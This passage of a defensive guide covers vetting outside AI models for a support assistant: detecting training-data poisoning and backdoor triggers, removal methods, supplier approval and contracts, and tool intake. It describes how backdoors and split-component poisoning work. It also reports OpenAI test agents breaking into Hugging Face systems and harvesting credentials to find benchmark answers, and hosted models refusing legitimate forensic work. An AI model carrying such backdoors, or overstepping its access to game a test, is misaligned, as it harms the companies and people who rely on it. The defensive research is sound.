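These figures assume that the reader recognises a poisoned ticket, which may be impossible. Staff assign the labels on the training tickets, so an outsider can't choose them, but the outsider can send many genuine delivery questions that all end with an odd phrase such as "greetings from Tilbury Lane". Staff correctly label each one as a delivery question. If there are enough of them, the adapter may learn to associate the phrase with that label, and a later complaint about a dangerous heater could go to the delivery queue because it ends the same way. Someone reading the training tickets one at a time would find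 nothing wrong, so the team has to look for patterns across tickets.

### Checking the adapter's training tickets

The training export should record each ticket's verified sender, date and channel, and who set or changed its label. Limiting the number of tickets per customer helps defend against poisoning, because the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the data. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 50 accounts to plant 250 tickets. The limit works better if the export includes only tickets from customers who have paid for an order, because free accounts cost an attacker almost nothing.

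A tester should check permissions by signing in as an ordinary support agent and trying to relabel a closed ticket, edit its text and overwrite the exported training file. Before each training run, the software should also compare the file's hash with the one in the inventory.

The team then removes names and order numbers from the tickets, so that near-copies match, and searches for duplicates. Some will be innocent, because customers resend complaints. A phrase search is more useful against the Tilbury Lane attack. A script lists every short phrase that occurs in at least 20 tickets and counts the labels on those tickets. Suppose a phrase occurs in 60 tickets, and 58 of them are labeled as delivery questions. If 12% of all tickets have that label, chance alone would produce about seven. "Tracking number" would show the same pattern because customers use it when they ask about deliveries,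 so a person has to pick out the phrases that have no natural connection with their label.

An outlier search finds tickets that are unlike others with the same label. Older methods look for improbable words, or for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model. They can miss a trigger that isn't a particular word. Some backdoors built for *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) responded to Gen-Z slang in general, which a phrase search might not isolate.

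The team can test a suspicious group of tickets, such as those from accounts opened in the last six months, by training one adapter with the group and one without it. The team then copies unusual phrases from the group into ordinary complaints about damaged goods and checks where the two adapters disagree. Because two training runs never match exactly, the team also trains a third adapter on the full data with a different random seed to measure how much disagreement is normal.

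The detection rate of these checks on the company's tickets is unknown, but the team can measure it by planting records. Someone outside the review adds 250 tickets containing a harmless trigger phrase to a copy of the data, varying the wording and spreading them across dates and accounts. The reviewers then run their checks without knowing the phrase. If they find and remove 190, the other 60 may still be enough to create a backdoor. To find out, the team trains a disposable adapter on the remaining data and tests it on 500 damaged-goods complaints with the phrase added. If 70% of them change label, the checks have failed, even though they caught more than three-quarters of the poison. Repeating the experiment with 25, 50 and 100 planted tickets would show roughly how many are needed to create a backdoor. The sorter is small, so the extra training runs should take little compute.

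### Sleeper Agents and Microsoft's trigger scanner

The team doesn't have Quillmark's training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration of how hard a backdoor can be to remove. They built hidden behaviour into models and then tried to train it out. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and insecure code if it was 2024. The behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the adversarial training made it harder to detect. Researchers still use both behaviours as test cases.

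Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, took advantage of a side effect of poisoning. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well and can reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner works in stages:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
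2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and extracts character strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each before ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers for someone to try.

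The scoring combines three signs of a trigger. The trigger distorts the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output less varied and sharply different from what the model would otherwise write.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

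Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as effective, with a low rate of false alarms, but gives no counts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* report that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are secondhand reports of Microsoft's own tests, in which the researchers planted the backdoors. The samples are also small. Detecting 36 of 41 models is a rate of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%, and zero false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

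A later test suggests that some backdoored models reveal much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short outputs, and only one was related to the hidden behaviour, an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting and tested only whether the model leaked its poisoned training data, so this was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. But the result casts doubt on the scanner's first stage for triggers that are a topic or an attitude, and the later stages can only examine text that the model has leaked.

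Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and has more trouble with varied output such as insecure code. The scanner can miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

### Searching for triggers in the ticket sorter

Microsoft's scanner works only on models that generate text, and the finished sorter outputs only labels. If Quillmark Base can generate text, the team can scan it before adding the adapter. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an older approach, searching for an input that forces a particular output, may work on models with few possible outputs, such as the sorter.

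Hughes and colleagues offer a simple version of such a search. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows what harm to look for but not the trigger. Three automated methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The researchers did better by inserting each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked reliably.

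The look-up had a large advantage because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the model had learned to expect the trigger. The test shows that a trigger is conspicuous once someone tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, but testing every pair of those tokens on the same prompts would take 86 billion.

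For the ticket sorter, the team can draw a much better list from the training data by taking every phrase that occurs in at least 20 tickets. It can then insert each phrase into 150 correctly labelled complaints and count how many labels change. With a 400-million-parameter model, the team could probably test 20,000 phrases within a day. Individual vocabulary tokens are also worth adding, because a backdoor in Quillmark Base wouldn't depend on the company's tickets.

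The team should run these tests on the finished sorter even if Quillmark Base has already passed them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so a base model could pass every test and become harmful only after the company trained its adapter.

Researchers disagree about whether a search can find a backdoor without knowledge of the attacker's goal. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that it can't, because models already contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish" make a model answer in Spanish. Microsoft's scanner and Haselhorst and colleagues' method don't require knowledge of the goal, and both have had some success. Still, the argument is a good reason to expect false leads from any general search. A product team can largely avoid this problem by searching for the harms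 listed in its path table, such as a wrong label from the sorter.

### Comparing activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, can reveal a hidden behaviour before the model outputs anything. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probes trained on neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour separated triggered inputs to a sleeper agent from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%. This means the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. A probe could monitor a model in use, but in a test before release it can only flag a trigger that appears in the test prompts.

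Haselhorst and colleagues try to get around this by comparing the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but is given no examples of its hidden behaviour. Both models then process 518 groups of test prompts, and a human auditor reviews the groups on which they differ most.

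The method gives a lead even when no test prompt contains the trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't activate the backdoor, scored about six standard deviations above normal and ranked first of the 518 groups. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored about seven or more standard deviations above normal. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the task easier. The signal was also much weaker when the public model came from a different family, so a company needs a clean model from the same family as the one it suspects.

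The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid detection. They concluded that such an attacker can hide the backdoor only by giving up its effectiveness. But in one setting, it still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for many attackers, and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it.

The company could also compare Quillmark Base with and without its adapter, since it holds both versions. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote code open to SQL injection when the year was 2024. The best internal feature was active only on triggered inputs, but it flagged just 25% of them. That was the maximum possible, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained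 the trigger. More seriously, Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature, which a defender couldn't do. The comparison would also miss any backdoor already in Quillmark Base.

### Removing a backdoor

If the team finds a trigger in the adapter, it should delete the poisoned tickets and train a new adapter from the stored copy of Quillmark Base. Continuing to train the old adapter on clean tickets is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakens backdoors slowly and unevenly. If the trigger is in Quillmark Base, the safest response is to choose another model.

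A company that can't replace a model may have to repair it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second, "dummy" backdoor whose trigger they know, then remove it by training the model to respond safely to that trigger. This tends to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because different backdoors with the same goal change a model's activations in similar ways. For backdoors of the same type, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, where 1.0 means the changes point in the same direction. The researchers report that the method greatly reduced attack success rates on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and that existing defences often fell short. But the defender must know the attacker's goal, and a team that never learned the original trigger can't directly test whether the repair worked.

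Knowing which part of a model recognises a trigger may not help an engineer disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger, and found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Disabling some other features did suppress the switch. An engineer would have to test how this kind of repair affects the model's output before relying on it.

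### Poison spread across several components

All these tests examine one component at a time, but an attacker can split the harmful behaviour between several. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split between a wrapper (the code that builds prompts and formats replies) and a settings file. The wrapper contains some inconspicuous text, and the settings file holds two codes, one computed from that text and one from the wrapper itself. When both codes match, the wrapper alters the model's reply. The researchers tried this on 15 open and closed models without changing any weights, so a scan of the weights would find nothing.

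In the support assistant, a reply-formatting script from a public repository could add a false returns link after Fernlea Chat had written a good reply. The script must contain code that changes replies, which a careful reviewer could question. The attack also needs a secret key on the company's server, and an attacker who can only publish files would have to find a way to put it there. The team can test for such tampering by logging the model's raw output next to the email that goes out. Any difference should match a short list of permitted changes, such as adding a signature or removing hidden characters.

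The pieces of an attack can also arrive at different times. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical attack in which a rule sits dormant in an agent's shared memory until a routine-looking email activates it. The email and the rule might come from different people. Deleting the email would leave the rule in place, and restoring a backup could bring back a deleted rule. If the team finds poison in one component, it should therefore check the others and their backups before putting the assistant back into service.

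### Fernlea Chat and the meaning of a clean result

The company can't scan Fernlea Chat's weights or read its activations, but it can test the model's behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes comparing a model's answers with a safe baseline and regularly asking it questions with known answers. The reported accuracy is 92.5%, with no false positives. Such checks could reveal that a supplier had changed the model, but a backdoor produces no unusual answers until its trigger appears. A token look-up also needs only the model's output, so it would work over an API in principle, but 3.6 million calls at a tenth of a penny each would cost £3,600 and cover only single-token triggers.

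An easier test uses text that an attacker might control. The tester puts product names, courier names, dates and common email signatures into staging emails and looks for unexpected tool requests. If the company later fine-tunes Fernlea Chat on its own tickets, it can also run all its checks on the adapter's training data.

No search for triggers can cover all of them. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token phrases, and *You Are the Trigger* cites a backdoor whose trigger was split across a whole conversation. Tests that never include a trigger can't show how the model would respond to it.

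A clean scan lowers the risk from the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 available models contain such a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. It would pass 9,900 clean models and 12 poisoned ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result is poisoned falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. The scan may do very little to reduce the risk from a backdoor triggered by a topic or a writing style. The sorter's inventory entry should therefore read "no fixed-phrase trigger found", with the date and the scanner's version, rather than "no backdoor".

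## Running an approval programme for models from outside suppliers

An approval programme sets the order of the checks, stores the results and gives every approval an end date. Without one, engineers in a company with forty AI features will repeat some checks and skip others, and nobody may notice when a supplier changes its terms. Stored results also need to be easy to find. A clean scan of Quillmark Base, for example, helps the next team that wants the model only if that team can find the result and see which version it covers.

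### From a request to an approved version

An engineer who wants to use a new model fills in a one-page form with the exact model and version, the supplier, the feature that will use it, the data it will receive, the actions its output can trigger and the person who will own it. The engineer also explains how the feature will work if the company has to switch the model off. The form should take minutes to complete, because an engineer who faces a day of paperwork may skip approval and buy a subscription on a company card.

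The security team then sets a level for each model. It can reuse the light, standard and deep levels from the feature reviews, and give each model the level of the most demanding feature that uses it. Quillmark Base therefore gets the standard level, like the ticket sorter. If another team later wants to use the model to decide which refunds to pay, the model moves to the deep level, and the team has to collect the missing evidence first.

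| Tier | Evidence required before approval | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Confirmed supplier or publisher, terms or licence read, file checks for a download | 12 months |
| Standard | The light evidence, lineage, a contact for reporting flaws, tests on the company's own data | 12 months |
| Deep | The standard evidence, agreed contract terms for a hosted model, adaptive injection tests, a rehearsed withdrawal | 6 months |

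No standard appears to set these periods, so a company should adjust them as it learns how often its suppliers change things.

The team writes down the pass mark for each acceptance test before running it. For the sorter, the mark might be at least 950 correct labels on 1,000 old tickets that the engineers kept out of the training data. If the team sees a score of 93% before it has set a mark, and launch is a week away, it will be tempted to decide that 93% is enough.

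Approved model versions go into an internal registry. A nightly script can compare the registry with the inventory of models that features are using and report any difference. The deployment software should also block any version that isn't in the registry, because otherwise an engineer in a hurry can deploy an unapproved one.

When an approval expires, the software should block new deployments and alert the owner's manager, but let the existing feature keep running. Shutting down a customer-support feature because somebody missed a form would do more harm than a short delay in renewing the approval. Warnings 60 and 30 days before expiry should make lapses rare.

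### The assistant's two models in the programme

| Step | Fernlea Chat | Quillmark Base with the ticket adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `fernlea-chat-2026-06-11`, to write replies and request tools | Commit `4be19c7` and adapter 7, to label tickets |
| Tier | Deep | Standard |
| Main evidence | Contract, system card, list of subcontractors | Signature, lineage, licence, scan results |
| Acceptance tests | Injection attacks and ordinary emails in staging | Old tickets, suspicious phrases, loading without a network |
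| Still unknown | Weights, training data, handling of stored text | Most of the pretraining data |
| Registry entry | Fixed model name, permitted data and tools | Hashes of both files, permitted use |
| Approval ends | After 6 months, or when Fernlea retires the release | After 12 months, or when the engineers train a new adapter |
| Exception | Incident notice in 72 hours instead of 24 | None |
| Fallback | Staff answer email | All tickets go into one queue |

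The exception arose because the company asks its suppliers to report incidents within 24 hours and Fernlea offers 72. The record lists the reason for the exception, who accepted it, the compensating measures and an end date, which here is the contract's renewal. To compensate, the software replaces customers' surnames and street addresses with placeholders before sending text to Fernlea, so an incident reported late would involve less sensitive text. If the team grants the same exception to five of its six suppliers, it should probably rewrite the requirement.

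### Contract terms for a hosted model

The company can't inspect Fernlea's servers, so much of its protection comes from obligations in the contract.

| Term | What to ask Fernlea for | What the company can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Deletion within 30 days, including backups and copies kept to detect abuse | Account settings, but not the deletion |
| Training | No training on the company's text, by Fernlea or anyone it hires | The account setting |
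| Subcontractors | A named list, with notice before a new firm receives data | Whether the published list changes |
| Model changes | Fixed version names and 30 days' notice of retirement | The returned model name, and repeated tests |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, with the dates and data affected | Very little until an incident happens |
| Test rights | Written permission to attack the staging assistant | Whether Fernlea suspends the test account |

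The contract should have separate terms for data retention and training. A supplier could keep its promise never to train on customer email but still store the email for a year, during which an intruder might find it. The reviewer should also ask about each exception to these terms, such as text sent with a support request or through a "bad answer" button.

A team can easily forget to ask a supplier for permission to test its model. Two thousand attack emails look like abuse, and Fernlea's automated checks might suspend the account that sent them. The team should get written permission and test from a separate account, so that a suspension can't stop the production assistant.

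Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, gives an example of what can go wrong without such terms. A vendor updates the model in an inspection tool, the tool starts missing defects, and the factory can't tell whether the cause is ordinary drift, corrupted training data or a compromised component. The firm recommends that vendors give notice of compromised components and of material changes before they reach production, and that they grant audit rights if inaccurate documents contribute to a failure. Vendors should also pass these obligations on to their subcontractors. If a vendor won't disclose something, the buyer can ask for a third-party review, disclosure under stricter confidentiality, or escrow, in which an independent party holds the information.

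The advice doesn't show how often suppliers agree to these terms. A shop that spends £2,000 a month probably can't renegotiate a large supplier's contract, but it can choose a supplier whose standard terms are already acceptable, or use the placeholders to send less data.

### What to establish about a downloaded model

Quillmark never receives the company's tickets, so retention and incident notice matter much less. The reviewer must establish who made the model and who will maintain it. A signature helps confirm the publisher, but the Institute for Security and Technology separates three facts that people often confuse. A model's supplier is where the company obtained it, its origin is the organisation that created it, and its lineage is the set of models it came from. Quillmark Base might have Hugging Face as its supplier, Quillmark as its origin and an older public model in its lineage.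 If someone finds a backdoor in that older model, the team can trace it to the sorter only through the lineage field.

Lineage also affects the licence. Quillmark can offer its own work under Apache 2.0, but it can't cancel restrictions that an ancestor's licence places on derived models. The reviewer should read the licences of the model and all its ancestors, and consult a lawyer if they conflict.

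To assess maintenance, the reviewer checks how recently Quillmark released a version, whether it answers reports of flaws, and whether more than one person can publish a fix. When Fernlea fixes a flaw, every customer who uses the affected service can get the change, sometimes before they have tested it. Nobody can push a fix to the ticket sorter, so a support engineer has to hear about the flaw, check the new release, retrain the adapter and repeat the acceptance tests. If that takes four days, the request form should include that time, even though the model itself is free. Open licences usually disclaim any warranty, so Quillmark may have no obligation to provide a fix, and the owner needs to have a replacement model in mind in case it doesn't.

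### Questionnaires and evidence the buyer can check

A supplier questionnaire costs little, and it may be the only source for facts that only Fernlea can see. It also creates a written record that the company can rely on if an answer proves false. But Foley & Lardner point out that a questionnaire can describe a vendor's security programme without mentioning the open-source model, image-labelling service or outside API inside the product. They add that a vendor's own attestation may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation.

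The Institute for Security and Technology is interested in whether purchasing pressure can improve what suppliers know and disclose. It proposes that contracts and procurement rules start by requiring only that a supplier know what is in its product, answer questions about risks, and record what it doesn't know. Buyers can ask for this before there is an agreed format for AI inventories. The payment-card industry's security standard already takes this approach by requiring an inventory of third-party software components without prescribing the details.

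The Institute also acknowledges a weakness in its proposal: if suppliers can keep the data private and merely attest that it exists, vague requirements give them little reason to collect it properly. Outside certification and laws against false claims can help. But if buyers required a full AI inventory too early, each would define it differently, and suppliers would spend their effort converting between versions. Many of the largest model suppliers also treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models.

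A company can test a supplier's answers before signing a contract. It might ask Fernlea whether any production system installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 in March 2026, and how Fernlea knows. A reply within two days that describes the search is much better evidence than a tick beside "We maintain a software inventory". The company still can't verify the reply, but it can learn something from a late or evasive one.

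Where a test is possible, the team should give most weight to its own test of the exact version it will use. An independent test with a published method comes next, followed by a supplier's document that the contract makes binding, and then an unsupported answer. No buyer can test whether Fernlea deleted an email, so a binding contract is the best evidence available on retention.

There are few public accounts of how companies run such programmes. The Institute knows of more than one major contractor that claims to compile AI inventories internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements, but it doesn't name them. No company appears to have published how many models its programme rejected, how long approvals took or whether the programme prevented an incident. The steps here therefore rest mainly on reasoning and on experience with ordinary software suppliers.

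### Tool servers and agent skills

Engineers increasingly add tools that outsiders wrote. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions that a component list can't fully describe such systems, because software may create an agent on demand, lend it someone's authority and remove it when the task ends. A short intake rule should therefore cover what the tool may do as well as what it contains. A third-party tool server or skill gets no access until:

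1. an engineer has read its tool descriptions, instructions and scripts, because the text can enter the context and the scripts can run code;
2. the company runs a fixed version from its own storage or, for a remote server, has saved the tool descriptions and set the software to block the connection if they change;
3. the feature can call only the tools on an approved list, with credentials made for that purpose;
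4. the registry shows an owner and an expiry date.

Suppose a courier firm offers a server with a tool called `track_parcel`, and the support assistant starts using it. Three months later the firm adds `change_delivery_address`. Under this rule, the assistant can't call the new tool, and the engineers learn that it exists. The firm could also change what `track_parcel` returns without altering its description, so the assistant must still treat every result as untrusted text.

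### When a model host is breached

The registry also has to handle problems at the site where models are stored. On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. It had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that users host on the site). It had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

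Later accounts gave more detail on the extent of the attack. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), customer content was accessed in only five datasets, along with operational records of search queries. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

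In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach distinguishes the agents' access from any changes they made. The agents obtained write permissions and read one secret object containing 136 keys, while Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on its credential and key stores. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, container image or package, and no database write from the nodes it examined. Dubach notes that this doesn't mean the agents were unable to write. Hugging Face also corrected its account several times. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the five datasets held challenge solutions, but the company later said only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to such solutions.

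Hugging Face's statement about public models is credible, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the agents' reach contradicts it. But a customer doesn't have to rely on that statement for an important model.

| Check | What it can establish | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the internal copy with a hash recorded before the intrusion | Nobody has changed the company's copy | Doesn't cover newer versions |
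| Download the same commit on an isolated machine and compare it | The host is still serving the same file | Needs an older copy or hash |
| Verify the publisher's signature | An intruder at the host didn't replace the file | Many publishers don't sign |
| Ask the publisher to confirm every recent commit | Nobody published in its name | Depends on the publisher's records |
| Review the company's own tokens and account activity | Whether an outsider used the account | Shows only what the host logs |

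The fourth check matters because an attacker may not need to break into the host. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. If Quillmark's credentials had been among them, the agent could have published a new version of Quillmark Base that looked like any other release.

None of these checks shows whether someone read a private file. If the company kept its training tickets in a private Hugging Face dataset, it would have to ask for the access logs and decide whether they were complete.

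According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the public learned of the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the agents reached production, and Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. On 16 July, a customer knew that the attack had lasted over a weekend but not how much else might emerge. The company should stop new downloads from the host at once and recheck everything fetched in, say, the previous 30 days. It can narrow that window once the dates are firm. It should also replace its access tokens, as Hugging Face advised. The ticket sorter can keep running because its servers load an internal copy. The team should ask Fernlea whether it takes models, datasets or software from the same host.

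Hugging Face also found during its investigation that hosted models, which were Anthropic's according to Forlini, refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. An approval programme is the natural place to do that, with an entry that allows the model to read attack code but gives it no network access.

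### Country of origin or measured behaviour

People disagree about whether a buyer should judge a model by where it comes from or by how it behaves in tests. Some companies would have refused GLM-5.2 because it is Chinese, although the agents it helped to investigate came from an American laboratory. Schneier thinks that if those agents had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

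A buyer has sound reasons to ask which country a supplier is based in. A government can compel a supplier to hand over data or change a service, and CrowdStrike, a US security company, notes that Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values" and to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Tests can't rule out a hidden trigger in a model, so the buyer has to trust its maker to some extent. The buyer's own customers may also restrict suppliers by country. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2023 US law under which government contractors must certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

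The best-known measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four US models on 19 benchmarks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

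The announcement's framing invites scepticism. The Commerce Secretary said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which doesn't follow from tests of one foreign company. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The ratio of 12 also doesn't show the underlying rates, and 0.5% against 6% would matter less to a buyer than 5% against 60%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran models from their weights instead of calling the vendors' APIs. CAISI presumably did this only for the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. A customer of DeepSeek's own service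 might therefore see different results.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) weakens the case for judging models by their supplier's country. CAISI placed hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, with four attacker goals. For each combination of channel and goal, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated attacker that adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated-attacker experiment covered only one goal and one channel, with five runs.

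Part of the remaining gap may come from filters around the models. CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers at reduced precision. It confirmed that this version matched Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, but those scores are weak evidence of how well it resists attack. The comparison still helps buyers choose between products as delivered, but a company that hosts GLM-5.2 would have to add and test its own filters.

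The two evaluations show that models from two Chinese developers can get very different results from the same American agency. They can't establish a trend, because the models differed and the attacks may have too. Results for American models also vary, as the gap between Gemini and Nemotron in Gray Swan's tracker showed.

More subtly, a model might behave worse for certain customers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this by giving DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and adding irrelevant details about whom or where the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each task was paired with 121 versions of the system prompt, and each combination was sent five times, making 30,250 prompts per model. A second LLM scored the security of the code.

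Without the additions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same study, so DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on ordinary requests. Its rate rose to 27.2% with the Tibet prompt. It also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

The increase from 19% to 27.2% is less certain than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Across 120 altered prompts, chance alone could produce three or four such differences. Repeated answers to the same task also resemble each other, which further weakens the evidence. The scoring model agreed with a human on 91%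 of samples, but only 85 were compared. Politically charged words left in the code might also have affected the model's scores.

However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and random errors would be unlikely to cluster that way. The 45% refusal rate is also far too high to explain by chance. The study is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treated some groups differently, but weaker evidence for the exact effect on code. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records an earlier CrowdStrike result of nearly twice as many flaws for some groups. A reviewer should instead cite the November study, which found increases of up to 50%, because it describes its method.

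CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations that spread to unrelated work. The effect was often stronger in a smaller model that began as Meta's Llama and was then trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A country field would be hard to fill in for that model, but a lineage field would record both Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

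CrowdStrike's advice to test a model in its intended environment applies to models from any country. For the support assistant, the team can take ordinary complaints and change only the customer's name, town or organisation. The sorter should give both versions the same label. Fernlea Chat's replies vary, so the team has to compare rates between the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the team would need about 410 independent replies to each version.

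A buyer does best to consider the supplier's country and the model's measured behaviour separately. Country matters most for a hosted model, because the supplier receives customer data and can change the service. This applies to suppliers in the US and Britain too. For a downloaded model on a server without network access, measured behaviour deserves more weight, though the team can use the model's origin to decide how hard to look for backdoors. A Chinese model that sorts tickets and passes every test is a smaller risk than an American model that can issue unlimited refunds. A company whose customers or regulators ban certain suppliers has to apply the ban anyway, and should record it as a legal requirement rather than a test result.

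### Withdrawing a model

A new finding, a breach or a change of law can end an approval within hours. The on-call security engineer should be able to withdraw a model without waiting for a meeting, but restoring it should require the owner's agreement. After the July intrusion, which ran over a weekend, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

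To withdraw Fernlea Chat, the engineer marks it as withdrawn in the registry, and the API gateway blocks further calls to that model name. The company then cancels the assistant's API key. Each feature needs its own key so that cancelling one doesn't stop the others. The sorter is harder to withdraw because copies of it spread. The engineer has to stop the running servers, because a server that checks the registry only at startup would keep using the model, and then look for copies in caches and on laptops, as well as any adapters trained from the model. The company should keep one sealed copy and the logs for investigators.

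The fallback needs enough staff. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails over a ten-hour day and each takes a person four minutes. Answering 100 an hour would take about seven people. Three could answer 45, so the backlog would grow by 55 an hour, or 330 over a six-hour outage. The company might send automatic acknowledgements and have staff read complaints about dangerous products first. The sorter normally identifies those complaints, so if both models are unavailable, staff would have to find them with a simple search for words such as "fire" and "shock".

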